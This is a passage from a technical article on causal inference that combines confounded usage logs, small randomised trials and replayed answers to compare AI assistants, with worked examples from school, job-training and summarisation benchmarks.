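They illustrate this with a simulation in which the trial covers only values of *x* between −1 and 1, while the log extends to about −3 and 3. The true effect is 0.75*x*² + 2*x* + 1, and a hidden factor adds *x* to the effect in the log. At *x* = 3, the true effect is 13.75 and the effect in the log is 16.75. The best straight-line fit to the true effect within the trial's range gives only 7.25 at *x* = 3. But the bias is a straight line, so the analyst can learn it from the trial and subtract 3 from the log's figure.

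The method can fail badly if the bias curves outside the trial's range. Suppose the hidden factor added *x*³ instead. The best straight line between −1 and 1 is then 0.6*x*, which stays within 0.4 of the true bias there. At *x* = 3, the line predicts a bias of 1.8 when the true bias is 27, and a small trial would show little sign of this error.

Kallus and colleagues point out that their assumption is weaker than the usual one, that the log has no hidden confounding, because θ = 0 is one of the straight lines they allow. This is correct, but it doesn't show that hidden confounding tends to follow a straight line. They prove that if the bias does follow a straight line, the estimate converges on the true effect as both datasets grow. The proof also requires that the log include the kinds of people who were in the trial, and that people with the same traits respond alike in both.

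### How they spoiled the school data

Kallus and colleagues divided the pupils by location, which strongly predicts test scores. They randomly drew between 10% and 50% of the 2,811 rural and inner-city pupils for the small trial. The biased dataset contained the remaining regular-class pupils from those areas and all the regular-class pupils from urban and suburban schools. It included small-class pupils only if they scored in the lower half for their type of area. The researchers then deleted location from the data.

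This makes small classes look much worse than they are. The lower half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations below the overall mean. If small classes raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the biased data would show them lowering scores by about 0.6. The trial can reveal the error, but it contains no urban or suburban pupils.

Experimental grounding gave more accurate estimates than methods that used only the trial or only the biased data. This held whether Kallus and colleagues fitted ω̂ with ridge regression or random forests, and larger trials improved the estimates further. They present the errors only as curves. Nobody knows the true effect for a single pupil, so they measured error against held-out pupils' effect scores. Noise in those scores adds to every method's error, so the height of the curves is a poor guide to how far the estimates are from the true effects.

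The test was probably also easier than most. Dropping the higher-scoring small-class pupils lowers the apparent effect for every kind of pupil, especially those with traits that predict high scores. A weighted sum of traits can capture much of this bias. A confounder that helped some pupils and harmed others in no simple pattern would be a harder test.

Other researchers have repeated the exercise. *Causal-ICM* (2024) used 422 trial pupils and 2,593 biased records, and found that experimental grounding with random forests did about as well as its own newer method. In *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025), the error fell as more pupils went into the trial. But increasing the trial's share also shrank the biased dataset and reduced its bias, so the drop in error cannot be attributed to the larger trial alone. *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects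 in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025) avoided this problem by holding the additional dataset at 1,000 pupils while the trial grew. Once the trial was large, estimates from the trial alone were among the most accurate.

### How much weight to give the log

A company may want only one number, such as B's average advantage over A. It can then take a weighted average of the two estimates, with weight λ on the log and 1 − λ on the trial. If the log's bias is μ and the estimates have variances *v*_log and *v*_trial, the expected squared error is

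λ²(μ² + *v*_log) + (1 − λ)² *v*_trial

The weight that minimises it is

λ\* = *v*_trial / (μ² + *v*_log + *v*_trial)

This formula is the special case for independent estimates. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) starts from the general version. Using the best weight, λ\*, reduces the squared error by a proportion λ\* compared with using the trial alone.

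In the example with assistants A and B, the trial's standard error of 4.3 points means a variance of 0.00185. The log's bias is 12 points, because it shows A ahead by 2 when B is really ahead by 10, and its variance is only about 0.000004. The best weight on the log is therefore

0.00185 / (0.0144 + 0.000004 + 0.00185) ≈ 11%

Now suppose the company has recorded most of what matters about its users, and adjusting for it cuts the bias to 2 points. The squared bias falls from 0.0144 to 0.0004, and the best weight rises to 82%.

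| Known bias of the log | Best weight on the log | Fall in squared error | Typical error (trial alone: 4.3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 11% | 11% | 4.0 points |
| 2 points | 82% | 82% | 1.8 points |

More log data would barely help in the first case. The log's variance is almost 4,000 times smaller than its squared bias, so the best weight would be 11.4% even with an infinite log. With 1,000 users per assistant instead of 100,000, it would be 11.1%. Asking users about their expertise would help the company far more than collecting another million ratings.

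### The cost of not knowing the bias

If the company knew the bias was 12 points, it could subtract that from the log's estimate and would hardly need the trial. In practice it has to estimate the bias from the gap between the log's estimate and the trial's, and that gap has the same standard error as the trial, 4.3 points. Subtracting the estimated bias from the log's estimate gives back the trial's estimate. As Oberst and colleagues note, when the two estimates are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the effect.

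A partial solution is to put the squared gap in place of μ² in the formula for λ\*. Oberst and colleagues use this rule as a reference for judging others. Assuming that the trial's chance errors follow a normal distribution, we can calculate what it would do for the two assistants:

| True bias of the log | Change in squared error if the bias is known | Change if the company estimates it from the trial |
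|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −82% | −45% |
| 12 points | −11% | +25% |

The company loses almost half of the possible gain with the smaller bias, and would do better to ignore the log with the larger one. The break-even point is a bias of about 6 points.

The combined estimate is worse than the trial alone when the trial happens to err in the same direction as the log. Suppose B's true lead is 10 points but the trial finds a lead of only 2. The gap between the trial and the log is then 4 points, so the rule gives the log a weight of 54% and the combined estimate puts the two assistants about level. That estimate is off by about 10 points, compared with 8 for the trial alone.

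For a single effect, any method that beats the trial at some levels of bias must do worse at others. Oberst and colleagues compared the reference rule with four published methods in simulations. In an example where the trial and the log were equally precise, the reference rule improved on the trial until the bias reached about two standard errors, a higher limit than for any of the other methods. For all but one method, biases of three to five standard errors did the most harm, because they are large enough to spoil the estimate but still hard to detect. When the bias was much larger, these methods gave the log very little weight, so it did little harm.

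### Job training and cross-validation

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, choose the weight by checking combined estimates against trial data that they have held back:

1. Divide the trial participants into five groups.
2. For each candidate λ, combine four of the groups with the whole log and estimate the effect.
3. Compare that estimate with the effect in the remaining group, and square the difference.
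4. Repeat with each group held back in turn, and choose the λ with the smallest average.
5. Combine the whole trial with the log, using that λ.

Yang and colleagues applied this to the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American job-training trial of the 1970s. It is a standard test case because the economist Robert LaLonde used it in 1986 to show that non-experimental methods of the time often failed to reproduce a trial's result. In the version Yang and colleagues used, 185 people received training and 260 did not. The trained group earned about $1,800 more on average in 1978.

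To make a biased log, they kept the trained participants and replaced the untrained ones with people from two national surveys, the PSID and the CPS. The 2,490 people from the PSID earned $21,600 on average, while the trial's untrained group earned $4,600. Comparing the trained participants with the PSID group therefore suggests training cut earnings by about $15,200.

Yang and colleagues made the comparison first without adjustment, then adjusting for earnings in 1975, and then adjusting for all the recorded traits, including age, schooling, race and earlier employment. To measure errors, they also created synthetic data that resembled the real data but had a known effect. The fifth column below gives the gap between the log and the trial, divided by the trial's standard error. The last column shows how the typical error in the synthetic data compared with the error from using the trial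 alone.

| Survey and adjustment | Trial alone | Log alone | Combined | Gap in standard errors | Change in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSID, none | $1,794 | −$15,205 | $1,761 | 26 | +1% |
| CPS, none | $1,794 | −$8,498 | $1,740 | 16 | +1% |
| PSID, 1975 earnings | $1,750 | −$582 | $1,511 | 3.5 | +16% |
| CPS, 1975 earnings | $1,750 | −$78 | $1,465 | 2.8 | +19% |
| PSID, all traits | $1,671 | $4 | $1,282 | 2.5 | +14% |
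| CPS, all traits | $1,671 | $1,066 | $1,162 | 0.9 | −5% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that their estimates were closer to the trial's than the log's were in all 48 versions of the analysis they ran. That makes the method much safer than trusting the log or pooling all the records, which gave −$13,598 in the worst case. But no method could beat the trial alone by that standard, because the trial's own estimate is the benchmark. The synthetic data are a fairer test, and the combined estimate did worse than the trial alone in five of the six synthetic cases. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the large bias in the surveys and the small size of the trial.

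The pattern matches the one Oberst and colleagues found. Cross-validation easily rejected a log that was wrong by 26 standard errors and benefited from one that was wrong by 0.9, but it gave too much weight to logs in between. Each held-back group has only 89 people, so its measured effect has a standard error of about $1,500, which makes a $2,000 error in the log hard to detect.

The weights that Yang and colleagues report are also easy to misread. For the unadjusted CPS comparison, the average λ was 0.3, but the combined estimate moved only $54 towards the log's estimate, or 0.5% of the way, because λ weights two measures of fit, not the two estimates. Few people in the log received training, so changing the training effect hardly changes how well the model fits the log, and the combined estimate stays close to the trial's.

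They prove that once the trial is large enough, the expected squared error is at most a constant divided by the number of trial participants, however biased the log is. This constant can be larger than the trial's own, so the losses in the table don't contradict the theorem. For a simple average, they also prove that any method with this protection can improve on the trial by at most a constant factor, even if the log is unbiased. With 400 participants, a safe method might be as accurate as a trial of 800, but not a trial of a million, because it has only those 400 to check the log against.

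### Shrinking several estimates together

The prospects are better when a company wants to know several effects at once, such as B's advantage in each of six groups of users. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, move every group's trial estimate the same fraction of the way towards the log's estimate. *Shrinkage* is the statistical term for this kind of movement. The fraction is

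λ = Σₖ *dₖvₖ* / Σₖ *dₖ*(*gₖ*)²

where *vₖ* is the variance of the trial's estimate for group *k*, *gₖ* is the gap between the log and the trial in that group, and *dₖ* is the group's importance. If the fraction exceeds 1, a refined version sets it to 1.

If each of the six groups counts equally and has a trial standard error of 10 points, and the gaps are 5, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 points, then the average squared gap is 233 and the variance is 100, so λ is 100/233, or about 43%. If B was ahead by 20 points in the trial and by 5 points in the log for one group, the combined estimate would be about 13.6 points.

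Rosenman and colleagues prove that this reduces the expected total squared error, whatever the log's biases, provided that no group accounts for more than a quarter of the weighted variance Σ*dₖvₖ*. This condition requires at least four groups. The guarantee is possible because the weight depends on several gaps, whose chance errors partly average out, rather than on a single lucky or unlucky one. It covers only the total error, so the estimate for a particular group may still get worse. The proof also assumes that the true effect in each group is the same in the trial and the log, and that the analyst knows the variances.

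The guaranteed gain from shrinkage can be tiny. In simulations with 10,000 people in the log and 1,000 in the trial, the log's squared error was about 50 times the trial's with six groups and 15 times with 20. Shrinkage reduced the trial's squared error by about 1% with six groups and 5% with 20. When Rosenman and colleagues reweighted the log to correct for the recorded confounders before applying shrinkage, the reductions rose to about 25% and 40%, even though one confounder remained hidden.

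They also propose a version that shrinks the noisiest trial estimates most. *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (2022) extends the idea to designing a trial that will work well with the shrinkage applied afterwards.

### Testing a log against a trial

A company could avoid choosing a weight by testing whether the log and the trial agree and using the log only if they do. The simplest test is to divide the gap between their estimates by its standard error and leave out the log if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

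In the example, the expected gap of 12 points is 2.8 standard errors, so the company would reject the log in about 80% of trials. In the other 20%, it would conclude that the log and the trial agreed. If it then weighted each estimate by its precision, as is standard, the log would get 99.8% of the weight and the company would report that A was ahead by about 2 points. On average, the whole procedure has roughly twice the squared error of the trial alone. The test would fail to detect a bias of 6 points about 70% of the time.

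Failing to reject may therefore mean only that the trial was small. It would be more useful to report the range of biases consistent with the trial. If the gap were 6 points, for example, the bias could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 14 points.

A log can also pass because its errors cancel out. If it favoured A by 12 points among frequent users and B by 12 points among equally many occasional users, its average would be right even though relying on it would lead to the wrong choice for both groups. Many newer tests therefore compare effects among people with the same recorded traits. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) applied such a test to 4,165 STAR pupils after making school location a hidden confounder, and detected the confounding.

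A failed test is ambiguous too. The difference may come from confounding, from effects that really differ between the two populations, or from both, according to Armendariz and Huber's *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026). They suggest first comparing several trials with one another. If the trials agree across sites, a later disagreement with the log is more likely to come from confounding. But the trials may not agree. Their survey describes work by Chen and colleagues in which individual effects estimated by many machine-learning methods failed to carry over from one large trial to another.

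The model can also be wrong. *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (2026) treated a tenth of the STAR data as a trial and the rest as a log. (CATE stands for "conditional average treatment effect", the average effect among people with given traits.) The paper's test gave small p-values when the researchers added hidden confounding. It also rejected all four fitted models when the researchers made the effect of a small class depend on race but left race out of the models. A company that sees such a rejection should check whether its model is missing relevant traits before it discards the log.

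With enough data, a yes-or-no test rejects almost any real log, because some slight confounding is nearly always present. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests whether the confounding exceeds a given strength. The paper defines strength as the largest factor by which a hidden trait can multiply or divide a person's odds of getting the treatment. In the example, the odds of choosing B are 4 for experts, 1/4 for novices and 1 for users as a whole, so the strength is 4.

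For each supposed strength, the analyst works out the range of true effects that could have produced the log, and rejects the strength if the trial's result lies clearly outside that range. The lowest strength not rejected is a lower bound on the real one. Like the other tests, this assumes that people with the same recorded traits benefit equally in the trial and the log. For the two assistants, the range first reaches B's true 10-point advantage at a strength of about 1.6, so even unlimited data would show only that the strength is at least that high. With 200 users per assistant and a trial result of exactly 10 points, the bound drops to about 1.2. A low bound is therefore weak evidence that a log is safe, but a high one is good evidence that the company failed to record something important about its users, provided the assumption of equal benefits holds.

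## Two kinds of evidence for comparing models: replayed answers and a small trial

A company that has stored a user's prompt can send it to another language model and read the answer the user might have received. Nobody can similarly find out how a pupil from a regular first-grade class would have done in a small one. But replaying the prompt doesn't show what the user would have thought of the new answer. Jin and Syrgkanis's method for comparing models therefore uses replay to get the missing answers and a small randomised trial to get the judgements.

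Confounding can arise when users pick their own model or when an automatic router picks for them. In an example from Frauen and colleagues, a router sends harder prompts to a larger model, which then looks worse than it is. Analysts can correct for this if the log stores everything the router used, but Frauen and colleagues say it is an open question whether real logs store enough.

### Five variables and three sources of data

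The causal graph in Jin and Syrgkanis's paper has five variables: the recorded context (the prompt and anything else the model receives), the user's hidden traits, the chosen model, the answer, and the rating. The hidden traits affect both the choice of model and the rating. The graph has no arrow from the hidden traits to the answer, because the model receives only the recorded context. It also has no arrow from the model to the rating, so the model can affect the rating only through the answer, and its name, speed and price must make no difference.

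The company has three sources of data:

- The *log* is large, but users chose the models in it.
- The *trial* is small, and chance assigned the models.
- *Replay* produces answers from any available model to stored prompts, but no ratings.

Suppose assistants A and B from the earlier example differ only in how often they give a detailed answer instead of a short one. A does so 40% of the time and B 80%. Half of the users are experts, as before.

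| | Experts | Novices | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with a short answer | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Satisfied with a detailed answer | 75% | 95% | 85% |

These numbers reproduce the old ones. For instance, A satisfies 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 75 = 60% of experts, and B satisfies 70%.

### The theorem and its proof

Jin and Syrgkanis make five assumptions:

- *A1, randomisation*: in the trial, chance decides which model a user gets.
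- *A2, valid replay*: replayed answers follow the same distribution as the model's live answers, and the trial could have contained any answer that replay produces.
- *A3, stable judgements*: a person with given hidden traits would judge the same answer to the same prompt alike in the log, in the trial and after deployment.
- *A4, no hidden influence on answers*: given the recorded context and the model, the answer does not depend on the user's hidden traits.
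- *A5, matching prompts*: the trial's prompts come from the population over which the company wants to average.

Their theorem is that the trial and replay together identify how well each model in the trial would do, both for a given prompt and on average. The proof has four steps:

1. By A1, the users assigned to each model have the same mix of hidden traits. By A4, the model's answers don't depend on those traits. So the people who got a detailed answer in the trial are the same mix as those who got a short one, and the trial's satisfaction rates of 60% and 85% hold for users in general. Call this rate *r*\*(*x*, *m*) for answer *m* to prompt *x*.
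2. By A3, the same rates would apply if the company gave everyone one model.
3. By A2, replay shows how often model *a* would give each answer. The model's value for a prompt is therefore

 *q*(*x*, *a*) = Σ_m *p*(*m* | *x*, *a*) · *r*\*(*x*, *m*)

4. By A5, averaging *q* over the trial's prompts gives the model's overall value.

In the example, A's value is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 85 = 70% and B's is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 85 = 80%, both correct. The proof does not use the log, so the theorem holds however confounded the log is. Jin and Syrgkanis use the log only afterwards, to estimate *r*\* with less error.

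### What replay adds to a trial

The theorem is not very surprising, because the average trial rating of a model in the trial already identifies that model's value without any replay. Replay makes the estimate more precise, because the company can pool ratings of similar answers from different models.

With 200 users per assistant, the plain comparison had a standard error of 4.3 points. Those 400 users would see about 160 short answers and 240 detailed ones. B gives detailed answers 40 percentage points more often than A, so its lead is 0.4 times the difference in satisfaction between the two kinds of answer. If the company has replayed enough prompts to know both frequencies exactly, the standard error of the lead is

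0.4 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 240 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 160) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points. A plain trial would need nearly six times as many users to match it.

This gain depends on describing the answers correctly. If B's detailed answers were also more accurate than A's, treating them as the same kind of answer would understate B's lead. The company can check for this in the trial by comparing A's detailed answers with B's, but it would have only about 80 from A and 160 from B. The standard error of that comparison is 4.9 points, so the company could easily miss a modest difference in accuracy.

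Replay can also help with a model that nobody in the trial used. Suppose assistant D gives detailed answers 60% of the time. Its value should be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 85 = 75%. Jin and Syrgkanis state their theorem only for models in the trial, but the same steps work for D if the trial contained its kinds of answers and the other assumptions also hold for it. They don't work for assistant C, which asks clarifying questions, because replay would show what C asks but the trial would contain no reactions to it.

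### How far the log gets without a trial

In the log, 63% of short answers and 83% of detailed answers satisfied the user. The true rates are 60% and 85%. The log's rates differ from these because experts, who are harder to please, mostly chose B and so received more of the detailed answers. Combining the log's rates with replay gives 71% for A and 79% for B.

Scoring answers instead of models gives B a lead of 8 points, close to the true lead of 10, whereas the log's raw averages put A ahead by 2. The choice of model still affects who sees which answer, but much less, because both assistants give both kinds of answer.

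We can remove the remaining error by also recording which assistant gave each answer:

| | Chose A | Chose B | Average, weighted by share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with a short answer | 66% | 54% | 60% |
| Satisfied with a detailed answer | 91% | 79% | 85% |

The last column is exactly right, although its data come entirely from the log. It uses *front-door adjustment*, which Judea Pearl proposed in 1995 for cases where a hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022) explains the method's two stages. The analyst first estimates how the treatment changes an intermediate variable (here, the answer), then how that variable changes the outcome, adjusting for the treatment. *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023) covers the version with recorded common causes.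 Jin and Syrgkanis's graph has this form if the prompt is one of those causes.

Under Jin and Syrgkanis's own graph, the log is enough for identification if each model that users choose could have given each of the answers. Their claim that identification is impossible without randomisation, however large the log is, is therefore too strong. If A gave only short answers and B only detailed ones, two of the four cells in the table would be empty and the method would fail. Real language models are closer to this case, since two unrelated models almost never write the same text. An analyst could group answers by features such as length, but would then have to assume that the features capture everything people respond to. The trial doesn't need the models' answers to overlap, which is the better argument for running one.

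The front-door calculation relies on each model drawing its answers at random. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, call each such draw a "micro experiment". They propose storing, with every answer shown, at least one alternative the model could have given and its probability relative to the answer shown. From these records they can estimate the effect of a feature such as friendliness, even if hidden traits influence what the model offers each user. The estimate includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany friendliness in the model's answers, so if friendly answers are usually longer, part of the effect may come from length.

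### Six ways to use the log

The answers in a real trial don't fall into neat categories. The trial might have 200 ratings of 200 different texts, so the company has to estimate *r*\* with a reward model that generalises from one text to another. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six methods of fitting this model, all of them forms of linear regression on features of the prompt and answer.

| Method | Use of the log | Use of the trial |
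|---|---|---|
| Trial only | None | Fits the reward model |
| Log only | Fits the reward model | None |
| Log-learned features | Condenses the text into a few features | Fits the reward model on those features |
| Grounding | Fits a first reward model | Fits a correction to it |
| Cross-validated pooling | Contributes ratings with weight λ | Contributes ratings with weight 1 − λ and chooses λ |
| Residual pooling | Fits a first reward model and helps to correct it | Helps to correct it and chooses the weights |

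Grounding and pooling adapt the methods that Kallus and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used on the school and job-training data. To choose λ, Jin and Syrgkanis hold back all the trial ratings of certain models, predict those models' average ratings, and compare the predictions with the observed averages. Yang and colleagues held back people instead. Holding back models is a more relevant test for a company that wants to predict how an unfamiliar model will do.

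### Summaries of news articles

The summarisation benchmark uses 48 difficult news articles and 20 systems. Sixteen of the systems combine a prompt with one of two Gemma 3 models from Google, and the other four are simple systems that copy sentences from the article. The benchmark stores one summary from each system for each article. A language model scored every summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness.

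Jin and Syrgkanis simulated four types of user who weight the four qualities differently, and made the user's type the hidden trait. They drew both the "log" and the "trial" from the same store of scored summaries. Systems were assigned at random in the trial, and by a formula that partly depended on the user's type in the log. The benchmark compares ways of fitting the reward model. It doesn't test the assumptions about stable judgements and answers unaffected by the user, because the design makes them true. It doesn't test replay either, because it has only one stored summary for each article and system.

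Each method recommended a system for each of about ten held-out articles. *Regret* is how far the recommended system's score falls below the best system's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 48 settings that varied the confounding, amount of data and scoring formula, cross-validated pooling had the best average rank, 2.04 out of 6. Log only averaged 2.83 and trial only 2.90, while log-learned features came last at 5.62. Pooling's regret averaged 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 7.9% for log only and 8.8% for trial only.

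The next table shows how regret depended on the amount of data when a summary's score was a plain weighted average of the four qualities. The figures are means over 30 random repetitions.

| Method | 2,000 log entries, 20 trial ratings | 2,000 log entries, 200 trial ratings | 20,000 log entries, 20 trial ratings | 20,000 log entries, 200 trial ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
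| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Cross-validated pooling | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Grounding | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |
| Log-learned features | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 0.0365 | 0.0124 |

With 2,000 log entries and 20 trial ratings, an average of one per system, adding the log reduced regret from 0.0170 for the trial alone to 0.0128 at best. With 200 trial ratings, the trial alone did slightly better, with a regret of 0.0121 against 0.0128 with the log.

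The first row also gives a rough measure of chance variation. With 20 ratings, the trial-only method's regret was 0.0170 in one column and 0.0140 in another that differs only in the size of the log. The method ignores the log, so this difference of 0.0030 is due to chance. A gap of 0.0042 is somewhat larger than that, but a gap of 0.0007 is much smaller. With 200 ratings, trial only, log only and pooling are best treated as tied.

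The log-only method came second overall, and with 2,000 log entries it did as well as pooling, although it did not correct for confounding. This suggests that confounding did little harm in this benchmark, probably for the same reason as in the example with short and detailed answers. Every method here scores answers, and many systems can write a clear or concise summary, so users of different types rate similar texts. A company whose models write in very different styles should expect more bias.

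The scoring formula mattered more than the amount of data. Jin and Syrgkanis also tried a "sharpened" formula, under which a summary scores well only if it is nearly perfect on the quality its user values most. Averaged over the four combinations of data, regret rose from 0.0126 to 0.0423 for pooling and from 0.0147 to 0.0376 for trial only, so the trial alone now did better than pooling. The sharpened formula may well be closer to how real users judge summaries, since one invented fact can spoil an otherwise good one.

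The best method by ranking could also differ from the best by regret. In a separate comparison of 24 settings, grounding was the best of the six methods at identifying the top systems every time, but it had the lowest regret in only six settings, because a few bad recommendations increased its regret more than the many good ones reduced it.

### A correction that can make matters worse

Jin and Syrgkanis also used the fitted reward models to estimate each system's average score, first with the direct method and then with a doubly robust correction based on the trial ratings. One might expect the correction to improve the estimates, because the trial's propensities are known.

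With a small trial it usually increased the error. When 100 ratings cover 20 systems, each system's correction rests on about five of them. The typical error with 20,000 log entries was as follows:

| Reward model | Direct method | Doubly robust, 100 trial ratings | Doubly robust, 800 trial ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| Cross-validated pooling | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.033 |

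For the reward model fitted to the trial alone, the correction increased the error at every size tested, from 0.109 to 0.250 with 100 ratings and from 0.060 to 0.080 with 800. The correction is most useful when the reward model has a large bias and the trial is big enough to measure it.

A controlled experiment with an invented reward formula and repeated replays gave similar results on when trial ratings help. With 20,000 log entries and 20 trial ratings, pooling had the lowest regret at all six strengths of confounding. With the same log and 100 trial ratings, the trial alone did best at five of the six. Oddly, with 100 ratings but only 2,000 log entries, the log-only method beat the trial alone at the three greatest strengths of confounding. The trial-only results were the same for both log sizes, so the log-only method must have done worse with the larger log. More data may have let it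 fit the confounding more closely, but the gaps are all below 0.002 and could be chance.

### Patches for software bugs

The coding benchmark uses patches that AI agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Automated tests show whether each patch fixed its issue. Jin and Syrgkanis combined the test result with three measures of the patch's form: its size, how localised the changes were, and how closely it kept to the issue. They again invented the users, and resampled stored results to produce 2,000 log entries and 100 trial ratings.

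The best method depended on how much weight the score gave to fixing the issue. When the score counted only the patch's form, log-learned features had 0.0039 less regret than the better of log only and pooling. They had 0.0003 more regret when the weight was 0.25, and 0.0415 more when it was 1.

The features came from statistics about the patches, which describe a patch's appearance better than they show whether it works. The features explained 35% of the variation in scores when the scores depended only on form, and 8% when fixing the issue had full weight. More trial data cannot restore information that the features leave out. Before using features learned from thumbs or follow-up messages, a company could therefore use a few hundred trial answers to check how well those features predict the outcome it cares about.

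Jin and Syrgkanis advise companies to confirm any deployment decision with a live randomised test. Neither benchmark included a real choice of model or a real user's rating, so the experiments give little indication of how large the bias would be in an actual log.

### Memory and conversations

Assumption A4 is natural for a model that receives one prompt and knows nothing else about the user. It can fail for an assistant that remembers its users, like the earlier one that gave programmers more detail. Suppose experts like detailed answers 90% of the time and short ones 50% of the time, while novices like short answers 90% of the time and detailed ones 50% of the time. Assistant A chooses between detailed and short answers at random, with equal probability. Assistant B remembers who is an expert and gives each user the kind of answer they prefer. A satisfies 70% of users and B satisfies 90%.

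The trial's plain averages show this correctly. But if the company stored only the latest prompts, it would score the answers without knowing who received them. In the trial, three quarters of detailed answers went to experts, so 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80% of detailed answers satisfied the user. Short answers also had an 80% satisfaction rate. Replay shows that both assistants give detailed answers half the time and short answers the other half, so the method values both assistants at 80% and B's 20-point lead disappears.

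The remedy is to store B's memory with the prompt and treat it as part of the recorded context. The reward model can then learn that users whom B's memory describes as experts prefer detail. A company should also compare the method's estimates with the plain trial averages, which don't depend on A4. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the method's estimates, even though they are more precise.

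Replay can give wrong results if the model has changed. Athey and colleagues require the same model version, prompt and sampling temperature as in the original exchange. To test for changes, they suggest replaying each prompt several times and grouping the exchanges by how often the replays have some feature. Among exchanges where 30% of the replays are detailed, about 30% of the original answers should be detailed too. B would pass this test in the example, because half of its original answers and half of its replayed answers are detailed. The test would reveal more if the company ran it separately for different groups of users, where it knows the groups. Athey and colleagues note that providers have kept most, but not all, of their older models available. A company that plans to use replay should therefore save the replayed answers before a model is retired, or keep the weights if it has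 them.

A conversation is harder to replay than a single answer. The user's second message responds to the first answer, and a different answer would have led to a different message. If the company gives a new model the old conversation up to that point, the company learns only how the new model continues a conversation that the old model began. Jin and Syrgkanis accept that A4 fails in repeated exchanges and leave such exchanges for later work. Agents that use tools have the same difficulty. A new agent may search for documents that aren't in the stored context because the old agent never retrieved them. According to Frauen and colleagues, evaluating such sequences of decisions from logs remains an open problem.

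The trial must contain the relevant kinds of answer, and this requirement is hardest to meet for the models a company cares about most. If a new model solves problems that every model in the trial got wrong, replay will produce its correct solutions, but the trial will contain no ratings of correct solutions to those problems. The reward model may still score these solutions accurately, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so the company needs new ratings.

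### What the user would have chosen

A randomised trial that overrides the user's choice of model usually also discards the information in that choice. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) uses a story about a casino to show the harm this can do.

A casino has four slot machines. A gambler's preferred machine depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The casino knows this and sets each machine to pay least to the gamblers it attracts, so people who follow their inclination win 20% of the time. An investigator sends gamblers to machines at random, finds that they win 40% of the time on every machine, and concludes that the casino meets the legal minimum of 30%. Neither set of data shows that any machine is better than the others. But a gambler who notices which machine they were about to play,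 and moves to the next one in the cycle, wins 60% of the time. This works because the gambler's inclination depends on the hidden circumstances, and so gives information about them even if the gambler doesn't know what they are.

For two options, a log and a trial together reveal how each group would do with the option it did not choose. In the original example with A and B, half of the users chose B and 74% of them were satisfied. The trial shows that B would satisfy 80% of all users. If *s* is the share of A's users whom B would satisfy, then

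80 = 0.5 × 74 + 0.5 × *s*

so *s* is 86%. The same calculation for A shows that it would satisfy 64% of the people who chose B. Moving A's users to B would therefore raise their satisfaction from 76% to 86%. Here the log does more than reduce error, because the trial alone could not give these figures. The calculation assumes that people judge an assistant alike whether they chose it or chance assigned it. It also doubles the trial's chance error: with 200 users per assistant, the 86% has a standard error of about 5.7 points.

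With three or more models, each equation has more than one unknown, so the company must record intentions in the trial itself. Forney and colleagues let a learning algorithm observe its intended choice, pick a machine, and keep separate results for each combination of intention and machine. Other gamblers' data cover the combinations where the intended and chosen machines match, and the investigator's experiment constrains the rest. In simulations of the casino with 3,000 plays, this algorithm won about 42 fewer times than a player who knew the hidden circumstances. A version that used intentions and other gamblers' results, but not the experiment, won about 65 fewer times than that player.

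The casino is an ideal case because its four machines correspond exactly to the four combinations of drunkenness and blinking. A user's choice of assistant is a weaker clue to expertise, since 80% of the people who chose B are experts and 20% are novices, but it can still matter. In the earlier case, where experts do 10 points better with B and novices do 10 points better with A, an ordinary trial would show no average difference, and the company might withdraw B to save money. B's users would then lose 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average. The company could have discovered this by letting trial participants choose a model from the usual menu, recording their choices, and then assigning models at random.

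## Correcting AI-judge labels with a random sample of human labels

A small random sample of human labels can also correct the labels of an *AI judge*, a language model used to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The judge can label every stored pair cheaply, but its errors are systematic, so collecting more of its labels does not average them out. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions included sample verdicts. When these were skewed towards acceptance, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, and measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points. An equal skew towards rejection did little harm.

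If people also label a few hundred randomly chosen pairs, their labels can serve the same purpose as the trial did in the school data.

### The prediction-powered correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a general way to combine a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. For an AI judge, it amounts to

corrected estimate = judge's average over all pairs + average of (human label − judge's label) over the audited pairs

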